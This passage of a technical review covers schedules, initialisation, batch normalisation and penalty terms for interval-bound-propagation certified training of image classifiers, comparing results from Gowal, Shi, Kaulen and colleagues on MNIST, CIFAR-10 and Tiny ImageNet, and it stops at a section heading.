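Morawiecki and colleagues kept the mixture but found training sensitive to the schedules of κ and the radius, and warned that finding the right schedules for a new dataset could take extensive experiments. In one of their runs with Gowal's schedule, on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, the clean error soon fell to about 20% while the verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. To address this, they added a third term that penalises the squared widths of the intervals at every layer, which gives the hidden layers a direct signal to narrow them.

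In 2021 Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, went further and left out the clean loss. They traced the instability of IBP training to two causes: bounds that explode in a freshly initialised network, and a tendency for too many ReLUs to end up permanently off. They addressed these causes directly, with a new initialisation, batch normalisation after every layer (which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread) and two penalties. One penalty applies when the intervals widen too much from the input to the hidden layers, and the other when the balance between active and inactive ReLUs is too uneven. The objective during the ramp-up is

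L = interval loss + λ · (tightness penalty + ReLU penalty), with λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/ε_train).

λ falls linearly to 0 as the radius rises, just as κ does in the schedule that ends at 0. The penalties take over κ's steadying job and follow the same timetable. After the ramp-up, training continues on the interval loss alone.

Shi and colleagues do not argue separately against the clean loss. Their objective follows from the aim of minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and their other changes dealt with the early instability. They used the clean loss only for the first epoch on CIFAR-10 and not at all on MNIST. After 160 epochs, their seven-layer network averaged 48.28% clean and 34.42% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 41.57% and 29.19% for the best certified IBP result in the table above, which took 3,200 epochs. This shows that IBP can work well without the clean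 loss, but because the networks differ, it doesn't show what the clean loss would have added. Without κ, however, there is also no direct way to set the final balance.

### The return of κ in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues report that later studies treated the κ transition as unnecessary. To test this view, they restored the transition and used an automated search to choose κ and the other training settings, seeking the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They then examined which settings had mattered most.

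They did this with functional analysis of variance (fANOVA), which Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) explains the procedure. A regression model is trained to predict performance from the settings. fANOVA then divides the variance of the predictions across the space of possible settings into shares that add up to 1, with one share for each setting and one for each combination of settings. A setting with a large share is worth tuning carefully.

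For plain IBP, the starting and final κ were both highly important in all three tests: CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. The κ settings were also important for CROWN-IBP in all three. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the transition is crucial for CROWN-IBP and that the field should not have abandoned it.

The importance of the starting κ seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that it hardly mattered. The way the 2026 search set the final κ may explain this. The search chose a starting κ and a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplied them to get the final κ, which kept it from exceeding the starting κ. Raising the starting κ at a fixed factor therefore raised the final κ too. If the variance analysis used the same two numbers, part of the importance of the starting κ is due to the final κ.

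fANOVA has a further limitation. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out that it needs a large and representative sample of settings, and that it does not show whether to turn a setting up or down. Only 30 of the 300 trials for each method and test were random. The search chose the rest where it expected good results, so the shares may describe that region better than the whole space.

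The direction has to be inferred from the configurations. The table shows three of the best IBP configurations for each test: the one with the highest clean accuracy, one from the middle and the one with the highest certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues' "end κ" values sometimes exceed the starting κ, so they are evidently factors that multiply the starting κ. The last column gives the products.

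| Test | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Starting κ | Final κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 75.26% | 54.29% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.20% | 28.33% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.87% | 32.83% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
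| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 34.24% | 20.79% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% | 21.60% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 31.92% | 21.82% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

None of the nine IBP configurations ends with κ at 0, and only one ends clearly below Gowal's higher value of 1/2. On Tiny ImageNet, even the configuration with the most certified accuracy still gives the clean loss 87% of the weight at the end of training. Within each test, configurations with a lower final κ have lower clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy, as in the 2019 experiments. The CROWN-IBP configurations are similar, with final values from 0.47 to 0.96. Kaulen and colleagues found that the larger κ values interacted with longer warm-ups and ramp-ups than earlier work had used. IBP gave better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy when training emphasized the clean loss more than was customary.

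The search criteria partly explain this result. Earlier tuning often aimed only for high certified accuracy, which favours a low κ. The 2026 search also took clean accuracy into account and excluded networks below a minimum clean accuracy, which was 40% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The IBP network that Zhang and colleagues trained with κ falling to 0 reached 41.57% in that setting, so it would barely have qualified.

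A comparison with Shi and colleagues' results suggests that the clean loss may improve clean and certified accuracy together, rather than only trading one for the other. Their best run of the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with no clean loss after the first epoch, had 48.94% clean and 34.97% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reached 50.98% and 35.35% with the same architecture and a final κ of 0.46. However, κ was not the only difference. Kaulen and colleagues used a ramp-up of 163 epochs, longer than Shi and colleagues' entire training run, and a training radius 1.47 times the test radius. They also certified the network with a complete verifier, whereas Shi and colleagues used only IBP bounds. The verifier alone could explain the 0.38-point gain in certified accuracy, but it does not affect clean accuracy. Measuring how much the clean loss contributed to the 2-point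 gain in clean accuracy would require a run that changes only κ.

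## Why training fails when the full radius is applied from the start

Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at radius 0.4 without raising the radius gradually. Every network failed, and the best reached 11.35% accuracy. A network that ignores its input and always answers "1" would get the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a "1", the most common digit.

The interval loss of such a network is about 2.30 at any radius, as it is when the logits have shrunk to zero. Gowal and colleagues attributed the need for a schedule mainly to interval bounds that explode in larger networks, but did not derive the growth. Shi and colleagues later derived it for untrained networks.

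### How interval widths grow in an untrained network

Let Δ be the width of a unit's interval before the ReLU, from lower to upper end, and δ the width after it. An affine layer multiplies the incoming widths by |W|. In an untrained network the weights are random, independent of one another and symmetric around zero. For a unit with n inputs in layer i, the expected width is therefore

E(Δ_i) = n · E|W| · E(δ_{i−1}).

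The ReLU halves the expected width. The interval from −0.2 to 0.6 in the earlier example narrows from 0.8 to 0.6. Its mirror image, from −0.6 to 0.2, becomes 0 to 0.2, with a width of 0.2. The two output widths add up to 0.8, and the same holds for any interval and its mirror image. Flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights mirrors its interval without changing the width, so with symmetric weights both versions are equally likely and the average output width is half the input width. Together, the two steps give

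E(Δ_i) = (n/2) · E|W| · E(Δ_{i−1}).

The growth factor for a layer with n inputs is (n/2) · E|W|. PyTorch's default initialisation, which Shi and colleagues call Xavier initialisation, draws the weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their average magnitude is 1/(2√n), so the growth factor is √n/4. For a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, that is 45.25.

Ordinary signals do not grow like this because positive and negative terms in a weighted sum largely cancel. A sum of n random terms has a typical size proportional to √n, while the sum of their absolute values is proportional to n. Standard initialisations choose weights on the order of 1/√n to keep ordinary signals at a reasonable size, and with such weights the interval widths grow in proportion to √n. Shi and colleagues also measured the factor in a seven-layer network, averaging over 100 random draws:

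| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal, used by Gowal and colleagues | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, uniform | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |

### The interval loss at the first step

The small MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues has two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 100 units and an output layer. At radius 0.4 each pixel's interval is 0.8 wide. With Xavier initialisation, the expected widths grow through the network. The first layer multiplies the width by √n/2 because no ReLU comes before it.

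| Layer | Inputs per unit | Growth factor | Expected width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Second convolution | 256 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Hidden layer | 3,200 | 14.1 | 90.5 |
| Output layer | 100 | 2.5 | 226 |

With elision, the average lower bound on a margin is about −151. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Training* that when the worst margin bound is negative, the interval loss exceeds the bound's absolute value by at most the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes). The interval loss therefore starts at 150 or more, whereas a constant answer has a loss of about 2.30. With the orthogonal initialisation that Gowal and colleagues used, the average bound would be about −1,000.

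Perturbations may be able to cause only a very small part of this width. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied the ratio of the exact output width to the width that IBP computes. They proved that in an untrained network of two linear layers, the ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden units, and is about 0.056 for 500 units. The ratio falls exponentially with depth. By their formula, it is below 0.0002 for seven linear layers with at least 500 units in each hidden layer. The proof for deep networks does not cover ReLUs, but their measurements on untrained ReLU networks followed the same pattern.

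Making all the weights smaller shrinks the exact and computed widths by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Training can therefore cut the interval loss from 150 to 2.3 without tightening the bounds relative to the exact range and without the network learning to tell digits apart.

### Why training gets stuck at a constant answer

The wide intervals also make nearly every ReLU unstable. In the example, the hidden layer's intervals extend about 45 on either side of centres that typically lie within 2 of zero. Shi and colleagues also report that almost all units are unstable at the start of training.

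An unstable unit's output interval runs from 0 to some upper end u. Consider what it can add to the lower bound on the margin between the true class y and another class j. If its weight in this margin is positive, the worst case is an output of 0, so it adds nothing. If the weight is negative, the worst case is an output of u, which lowers the bound. When every unit in the last hidden layer is unstable,

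m_j ≤ b_y − b_j,

where b_y and b_j are the constants that the output layer adds to the two logits. These constants are the same for every image. As long as all the last hidden units are unstable on all images, the average interval loss therefore cannot fall below that of the best constant answer.

The lower end of an unstable interval lies on the flat part of the ReLU, so raising it slightly does not change the interval loss. The upper end does affect the loss, and lowering it can only help. If all later units are unstable too, the same is true in the earlier layers. Gradient descent then lowers the units' biases and shrinks their positive weights. A unit could contribute to the margin if its whole interval rose above zero, but the gradient does not push it in that direction.

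The clean loss rewards telling the digits apart, so mixing it in works against the collapse. The interval loss alone rewards this too little, because with half-widths above 100, narrowing the intervals lowers the loss far more than raising the central margin does. The limit on m_j follows from the rules of IBP, and a best accuracy of exactly 11.35% is consistent with it. Gowal and colleagues report only the accuracy of the failed networks, so we can only infer that the networks collapsed this way.

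### Units that switch off

When the upper end of a unit's interval falls below zero, the unit becomes inactive. Its output is then 0 everywhere in the box, so it adds no width to the next layer. An active unit passes on its full width, and an unstable one passes on part of it. Shi and colleagues argue that training on interval bounds favours inactive units for this reason.

A unit that is switched off for an image contributes nothing to that image's classification and passes no gradient to the weights before it. If it is inactive on every training image, no gradient from either loss can reactivate it, and the network has lost part of its capacity. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) independently observed in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most units died during training with IBP and CROWN-IBP, and suggested that this could hurt performance.

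Shi and colleagues counted the units in a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They compared versions with and without the two steps of batch normalisation, centring (subtracting the mean) and rescaling (dividing by the standard deviation). The unstable share below is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Normalisation | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
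|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 42.64% | 30.09% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 44.64% | 31.93% |
| Rescaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 2.7% | 45.59% | 32.22% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 2.8% | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The accuracies in the last row match those of Shi and colleagues' full method, so these networks evidently also had the new initialisation and the penalties. Even so, nine in ten units were inactive without normalisation. Both accuracies rise with the share of active units, but the extra active units may not have caused the gain, since batch normalisation also helps ordinary training.

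A comparison with CROWN-IBP supports the proposed cause more directly. CROWN-IBP's linear bounds are exact for active units as well as inactive ones, so training with it should favour inactive units less. In one setting, Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of units were active under CROWN-IBP without any penalty for imbalance, a larger share than under their improved version of IBP.

How fast the radius rises also matters. When Shi and colleagues trained the seven-layer network with plain IBP, fewer than a tenth of the units were active or unstable with a 20-epoch ramp-up, and even fewer were with a 10-epoch ramp-up.

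### What a small starting radius changes

The expected widths in an untrained network are proportional to ε. In the small MNIST network, reducing the radius from 0.4 to 0.004 changes the average margin bound from −151 to −1.5 and lowers the interval loss to about 3.7. Gowal and colleagues started at a much smaller radius and raised it by 0.00004 per step on MNIST. One such increase would lower the average margin bound of the same untrained network by only 0.015.

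At a small radius, few intervals contain zero, so most units are clearly on or off. The lower end of an active unit's interval has a gradient, and raising that end can improve the margin bound. The interval loss is also almost equal to the clean loss, so training can lower it by learning to recognise the digits. The width term is small but not zero, and it pushes training towards weights that produce narrower intervals. If the radius rises slowly enough, the weights can adapt before the intervals become wider than the margins.

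Measurements from the first epochs on CIFAR-10 show the weights adapting. Shi and colleagues report the logarithm of the ratio between the average interval width at the last layer and at the input. With the standard initialisation, it fell from 16.29 in the first epoch to 11.90 in the fourth. If these are natural logarithms, the intervals were about 12 million times wider at the last layer than at the input in the first epoch and about 150,000 times wider in the fourth, an 80-fold reduction. Shi and colleagues suggest viewing the long ramp-up as a compute-intensive search for a better initialisation.

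The initial widths still matter when the radius is ramped up. When Shi and colleagues replaced Xavier initialisation with Kaiming, which makes the widths grow faster, the average certified accuracy of plain IBP on CIFAR-10 fell from 32.99% to 31.93%. Reducing the initial widths with an initialisation that sets the growth factor to 1 did not consistently improve certified accuracy until they combined it with their penalties.

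Increasing the radius slowly is better at preventing collapse to a constant prediction than at keeping units active. The networks in the table above had a ramp-up of 80 epochs, and most of their units still ended up inactive.

This imbalance also changes how widths respond to the radius later in training. The halving rule relies on intervals being as likely to lie above zero as below it, but Müller and colleagues found that trained networks have more units below. At a tiny radius, a ReLU layer with, say, 20% of its units active passes on 20% of the width. At a very large radius, nearly all units become unstable and the fraction approaches one half. Müller and colleagues proved that when the centres lean towards negative values, the average width after the ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it. A sudden jump in the radius can therefore widen the intervals by a larger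 factor than the radius grew, even in a network that has already adapted to a smaller radius.

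## Raising the radius: shape, length and final value

Starting at a tiny radius lets the network learn before its intervals get wide, but certification needs the full radius. A schedule therefore must specify when the radius starts to rise, how fast it rises and where it stops.

### The three phases of training

Let T_w be the number of warm-up steps and T_r the number of ramp-up steps, where one step is one update of the weights on a batch of images. At step t, the linear schedule of Gowal and colleagues works like this:

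1. Warm-up (t ≤ T_w): set ε = 0 and κ = 1, and train on the clean loss alone.
2. Ramp-up (the next T_r steps): let p = (t − T_w)/T_r be the fraction of the ramp-up completed. Set ε = p · ε_train and κ = 1 − p · (1 − κ_final).
3. Full radius (the remaining steps): keep ε at ε_train and κ at κ_final, and divide the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, by ten at two preset steps.

The settings differ between datasets. The ImageNet column refers to a version of that 1,000-class photograph collection reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

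| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 100 | 1,600 | 1,024 |
| Total steps | 60,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Total epochs | 100 | 3,200 | 160 |
| Warm-up steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Ramp-up steps | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Learning-rate cuts at steps | 15,000 and 25,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 | 120,000 and 180,000 |

On all three datasets the first learning-rate cut comes after the ramp-up, so the weights can still change quickly while the radius is rising.

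For an MNIST network with ε_train = 0.4 and κ_final = 1/2, step 4,500 is a quarter of the way through the ramp-up, so ε is 0.1 and κ is 0.875. At step 7,000 they are 0.2 and 0.75, and from step 12,000 they stay at 0.4 and 0.5. For CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255, ε_train is 8.8/255. At step 30,000, ε is 4.4/255 and κ is 0.75. The training radius passes 8/255 only at about step 50,500, halfway through training.

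The CIFAR-10 ramp-up alone lasts 1,600 epochs, but with such large batches an epoch contains only about 31 updates. Gowal and colleagues also tried 350 epochs with batches of 50, which comes to 350,000 updates, and reached a verified error of 71.70% at 8/255.

### Linear and smoothed ramps

Later work mostly replaced the straight ramp with a smoothed one. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as exponential growth over the first quarter of the ramp-up and linear growth after that. In auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing bounds that Xu and colleagues released in 2020, the early part is by default a fourth power, not a true exponential:

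ε(p) = ε_train · (256/13) · p⁴ for p ≤ 1/4

ε(p) = ε_train · (16p − 3)/13 for p ≥ 1/4

With these constants, the two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet. The table gives the radius as a share of ε_train.

| Ramp-up completed | Linear | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 38.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 69.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tenth of the way through the ramp, the smoothed radius is about one fiftieth of the linear one. It catches up by rising 23% faster than the linear ramp over the last three quarters. The slow start gives the network more time at very small radii, when its weights still produce the widest intervals relative to the input. Kaulen and colleagues report that the smoothed schedule gives better results, but they used it in all their runs, so their search does not measure how much it helps.

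### Initial weights that keep widths constant

Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by changing the initial weights, the normalisation and the loss. (The "short warmup" in their title includes the ramp-up.)

In an untrained network, a layer with n inputs per unit multiplies the expected interval width by (n/2) · E|W|. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, for which E|W| = σ · √(2/π). Setting the growth factor to 1 and solving for σ gives

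σ = √(2π)/n.

With 27 inputs, σ is 0.093, a little below PyTorch's default of 0.111. With 32,768 inputs, σ is 0.000076, about 42 times smaller than the default, because the default shrinks only as 1/√n.

The small weights also shrink ordinary signals, because preserving a signal's size takes larger weights than preserving an interval's width. With this σ, a layer multiplies the typical size of a signal by roughly √(π/n), or about 0.01 for 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the reduced variation in the outputs may harm the earliest part of training, when the radius is close to zero and the task is almost ordinary classification.

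### Batch normalisation after every layer

Batch normalisation rescales the signals to a standard size. Shi and colleagues compute its mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed images and apply the same normalisation to the interval bounds. Subtracting the mean moves the interval centres towards zero, so fewer units have their whole interval on the inactive side.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also widens the intervals again, which can weaken the effect of the new initialisation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this but found that normalisation did not cancel the effect. Earlier certified training had used batch normalisation in only some layers of some networks.

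### Two penalties during the ramp-up

The tightness penalty compares the intervals in each hidden layer with those at the input. Let w_0 be the average interval width at the input, w_i the average width before the ReLU in hidden layer i, and m the number of hidden layers:

L_tight = (1/(τm)) · Σ_i ReLU(τ − w_0/w_i)

The tolerance τ is between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.5, for example, a layer adds a penalty only when its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's.

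This penalty is nearly flat when the intervals are very wide. With τ = 0.5, halving a layer's interval widths from 1,000 to 500 times the input width lowers that layer's term in the sum, after division by τ, from 0.998 to 0.996. Halving them from four times to twice the input width lowers it from 0.5 to 0. The penalty therefore gives a much stronger signal if the widths start near the input's, which may be why Shi and colleagues found that the penalty fell faster with their initialisation.

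The ReLU penalty compares active and inactive units. Let c be the centre of a unit's interval before the ReLU and c̄ the average centre in the layer. For each layer, define two ratios:

A = (sum of c over active units) / −(sum of c over inactive units)

V = (sum of (c − c̄)² over active units) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over inactive units)

Both equal 1 when the two groups contribute equally. The penalty is

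L_relu = (1/(τm)) · Σ_i [ ReLU(τ − min(A_i, 1/A_i)) + ReLU(τ − min(V_i, 1/V_i)) ].

The penalty needs both ratios because A can equal 1 even when a layer is unbalanced. For example, if a layer has nine inactive units centred at −1 and one active unit centred at 9, the two groups' contributions to the mean are equal in size, so A is 1. But V is 81/9 = 9, so the second term penalises the layer. Shi and colleagues apply the ReLU penalty only to layers with at least one active and one inactive unit, since almost all units are unstable at the start.

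The weight λ of both penalties depends on the radius, not the step number, so a smoothed ramp keeps the penalties strong for longer. Halfway through the ramp-up, λ would be at 62% of its starting value, compared with 50% under a linear ramp.

### Which changes mattered

Shi and colleagues tested the changes separately with a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used a 70-epoch schedule with a 20-epoch ramp-up and a 160-epoch schedule with an 80-epoch ramp-up. Both ramp-ups began after one epoch on the clean loss. The table gives the average verified error over five runs.

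| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | none | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| convolutional layers only | no | none | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| every layer | no | none | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| every layer | yes | none | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| every layer | yes | tightness | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| every layer | yes | ReLU | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| every layer | no | both | 69.29% | 66.34% |
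| every layer | yes | both | 68.81% | 65.58% |

On the longer schedule, batch normalisation accounted for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained. Nearly all of that came from adding it after the hidden fully connected layer, where earlier networks had not used it. This layer has 32,768 inputs per unit and the largest growth factor in the network, so normalisation plausibly matters most there. On the shorter schedule, normalisation gained only 0.3 points, while the initialisation and the penalties together gained 1.1.

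By itself, the new initialisation lowered the error slightly on the short schedule but raised it on the long one. With both penalties in place, it lowered the error by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The standard deviations over five runs range from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

Even with all the changes, the longer schedule lowered the error by 3.2 points. It had more epochs both during and after the ramp-up, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a longer ramp-up. Shi and colleagues' runs on Tiny ImageNet isolate it better because they kept the total at 80 epochs. Lengthening the ramp-up from 10 to 20 epochs changed the verified error of their three architectures by less than 0.3 points, in no consistent direction. The clean error fell for all three, by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

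### Results and cost

The next table compares the five runs on the 160-epoch schedule with earlier results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The hours are Shi and colleagues' estimates of computing time summed over all GPUs.

| Method | Epochs | Verified error | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 68.44% | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 66.94% | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP, faster version by Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 66.62% | 58 |
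| IBP with batch normalisation after every layer | 160 | 67.01% (average) | 2.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | 160 | 65.58% (average), 65.03% (best) | 2.6 |

Plain IBP with full batch normalisation beat the 2018 result in a twentieth of the epochs, even though the 2018 training also used a PGD loss. Much of the saving therefore came from a better network architecture, not from the new initialisation or penalties, which added about 9% to the computing time and lowered the average error by another 1.4 points.

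The pattern is similar on Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255. Shi and colleagues reached a verified error of 82.36% in 80 epochs, while the best earlier result was 84.14% after 800 epochs. Plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached 82.84% on the same 80-epoch schedule. On MNIST at radius 0.4, their best error was 10.82% after 70 epochs, compared with 12.06% for CROWN-IBP after 200.

### An earlier attempt to relax the schedule

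The penalty on squared interval widths that Morawiecki and colleagues introduced in 2019 was an earlier attempt to make training less sensitive to its schedule. The term they added to Gowal's mixed loss is

Σ_k ‖u_k − l_k‖².

Here u_k and l_k are the upper and lower bounds in layer k. The added term has no weight or schedule of its own to tune. For fixed network weights, it grows with the square of the radius, so it is weakest at the start of the ramp-up and strongest at the end, the opposite of Shi and colleagues' penalties.

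To test their added loss term, Morawiecki and colleagues trained the small MNIST network for radius 0.4 and raised the radius 2.5 times faster than Gowal's schedule. With the original loss, training did not converge and the hidden intervals did not settle. With the added term, the verified error fell. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the original schedule, the verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 points lower with the added term than without it.

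On MNIST, the added term made training faster and more stable but didn't consistently lower the final verified error. After full training at radius 0.4, the verified error was 21.31% in the small network, 16.53% in the medium one and 15.58% in the large one, compared with the 20.74%, 17.5% and 15.01% listed for Gowal's method. The small network's clean error also rose, from 2.62% to 7.24%. A network can reduce squared widths by shrinking all of its signals, which doesn't tighten the bounds relative to the margins. Shi and colleagues warn that their own tightness penalty allows the same shortcut in networks without batch normalisation.

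Morawiecki and colleagues also reported a verified error of 60.12% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the small network in 2019. This figure is probably not comparable with later results, since the lowest error that Kaulen and colleagues list for this test in 2026 is 64.26%, even with a larger network, extensive tuning and a complete verifier.

### Training beyond the test radius

The final training radius can be larger than the certification radius. The box for radius 0.3 lies inside the box for radius 0.4, so a certificate at 0.4 also holds at 0.3. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each over a range of radii. The lowest verified error at 0.1 came from a network trained at 0.2, and the lowest verified errors at 0.2 and 0.3 came from networks trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they set ε_train 10% above the test radius.

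They attribute this to larger training radii producing robust networks that generalise better. Training lowers the interval loss on the training images, but margins on new images tend to be smaller. In the worked network with two inputs, the elided bound is the clean margin minus 4ε, so an image with a clean margin of 0.5 is certified up to radius 0.125, and one with a margin of 0.46 only up to 0.115. Training at a somewhat larger radius than the one used for testing allows for these smaller margins.

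A larger radius also strengthens the gradient towards narrow intervals. In the version of that network with an adjustable weight a, the bound is 0.5 − 2ε(1 + a), and lowering a tightens it without changing the margin. At a = 1, the slope of the interval loss with respect to a is 0.095 at radius 0.1 and 0.230 at radius 0.2, so doubling the radius makes this part of the gradient 2.4 times as large.

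Training at a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. Gowal's large MNIST network misclassified 1.06% of the unperturbed test images after training at 0.2 and 1.66% after training at 0.4. The training radius, like κ, therefore controls the balance between clean and certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues did not report a comparison with and without the extra 10% on CIFAR-10, so its benefit there is unknown.

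### Low epsilon overfitting

The network can also overfit to the small radii at the start of the schedule, which hurts it at the large ones later. Go, Byun and Kim (2021) call this low epsilon overfitting in *Rethinking Training Schedules For Verifiably Robust Networks*. They found it in both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and showed that it can spoil the results of even a simple linear classifier.

The problem can arise even in a linear classifier, where interval bounds on the margin are exact and so loose bounds cannot be the cause. In this example, the two classes are labelled +1 and −1. One strong input always equals 0.5 times the label, and ten weak inputs each equal 0.1 times the label. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, with all weights positive. An attacker can move each input by ε against the label, so in the worst case the strong input contributes 0.5 − ε to the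 margin per unit of weight, and each weak input contributes 0.1 − ε.

| Weights | Worst-case score, ε = 0.05 | Worst-case score, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on all eleven inputs | 0.95 | −1.8 |
| 1 on the strong input, 0 on the others | 0.45 | 0.2 |

At radius 0.05 every weak input helps, so training raises its weight. Above 0.1 the same weights do harm, and at 0.3 only the classifier that ignores the weak inputs is robust. The interval loss of a linear classifier is convex, so it has no poor local minima, a guarantee that deep networks lack. But even with a linear classifier, a training run of limited length, with a learning rate that falls towards the end, may stop before it has removed the weights it learned at the small radii.

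Go and colleagues propose a training strategy called BatchMix, which uses several radii within each batch. They report that it improved both IBP and CROWN-IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues still used the usual schedule in 2026, raising a single radius from zero.

### What retuning found in 2026

The search by Kaulen and colleagues tuned the length of each phase and the final radius. It allowed up to five warm-up epochs, whereas the work it built on had used at most one. The ramp-up could last from 10 epochs to three quarters of the training, and ε_train could be up to twice the test radius. The table gives these settings for the nine IBP configurations whose κ values appeared earlier.

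| Test and total epochs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Warm-up epochs | Ramp-up epochs | ε_train / ε_test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, 160 | 75.26% | 54.29% | 2 | 89 | 1.25 |
| | 71.40% | 55.54% | 3 | 67 | 1.03 |
| | 69.18% | 55.99% | 1 | 75 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 260 | 62.20% | 28.33% | 3 | 148 | 1.01 |
| | 56.87% | 32.83% | 2 | 129 | 1.00 |
| | 50.98% | 35.35% | 4 | 163 | 1.47 |
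| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, 160 | 34.24% | 20.79% | 4 | 51 | 1.40 |
| | 32.12% | 21.60% | 0 | 78 | 1.00 |
| | 31.92% | 21.82% | 1 | 80 | 1.03 |

Six of the nine use at least two warm-up epochs. MTL-IBP is a newer method that mixes the interval loss with an attack loss, and Kaulen and colleagues attribute its better results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 partly to a longer warm-up. Two of the three MTL-IBP configurations they list for this setting use the maximum of five warm-up epochs, so an even longer warm-up might do better.

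The finding that IBP benefits from longer ramp-ups depends on measuring their length in epochs rather than updates. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues' ramp-ups last 129 to 163 epochs, compared with 80 for Shi and colleagues. But Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 images, whereas the earlier work they cite usually used 128 on CIFAR-10. With those batch sizes, 163 epochs is about 16,000 updates and 80 epochs is about 31,000. The extra epochs may therefore help partly because they compensate for the larger batches.

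Kaulen and colleagues report that the size of ε_train strongly influenced IBP's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, with larger values giving higher certified accuracy. The table fits this at 8/255, where the configuration with the highest certified accuracy trained at 1.47 times the test radius. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the configuration with the lowest certified accuracy used the largest multiple of the test radius. It also ended with the highest κ of the three, 0.93, so the greater weight on the clean loss may have outweighed the effect of the larger radius. These effects can't be separated using single configurations.

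SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full box. Longer ramp-ups improved it on CIFAR-10, but shorter ones improved it on Tiny ImageNet. The listed configurations ramp up over 104 to 108 of 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only 25 to 44 of 160 on Tiny ImageNet. An epoch on Tiny ImageNet has twice as many images, so the gap in updates is smaller, with about 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 to 9,000 on Tiny ImageNet.

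This doesn't seem to hold for Tiny ImageNet in general, because the MTL-IBP configurations there have ramp-ups of 86 and 87 epochs. The size of SABR's box may explain the difference. In its Tiny ImageNet configurations, the box is only 0.1% to 0.2% as wide as the full one, compared with 1.2% to 2.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Intervals that start so narrow are unlikely to grow very wide as they pass through the network, so the network may need less time to adapt to them. MTL-IBP propagates the full box, though it gives the resulting loss very little weight.

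## How tight the interval bound becomes after training, and what that costs

Training on the interval loss makes IBP's bounds much tighter but lowers clean accuracy. Tightness is how close IBP's bound comes to the exact answer for a given network, and it is separate from the network's accuracy and robustness. For example, a network that has collapsed to a constant output has exact IBP bounds but is useless.

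### One network, two verifiers

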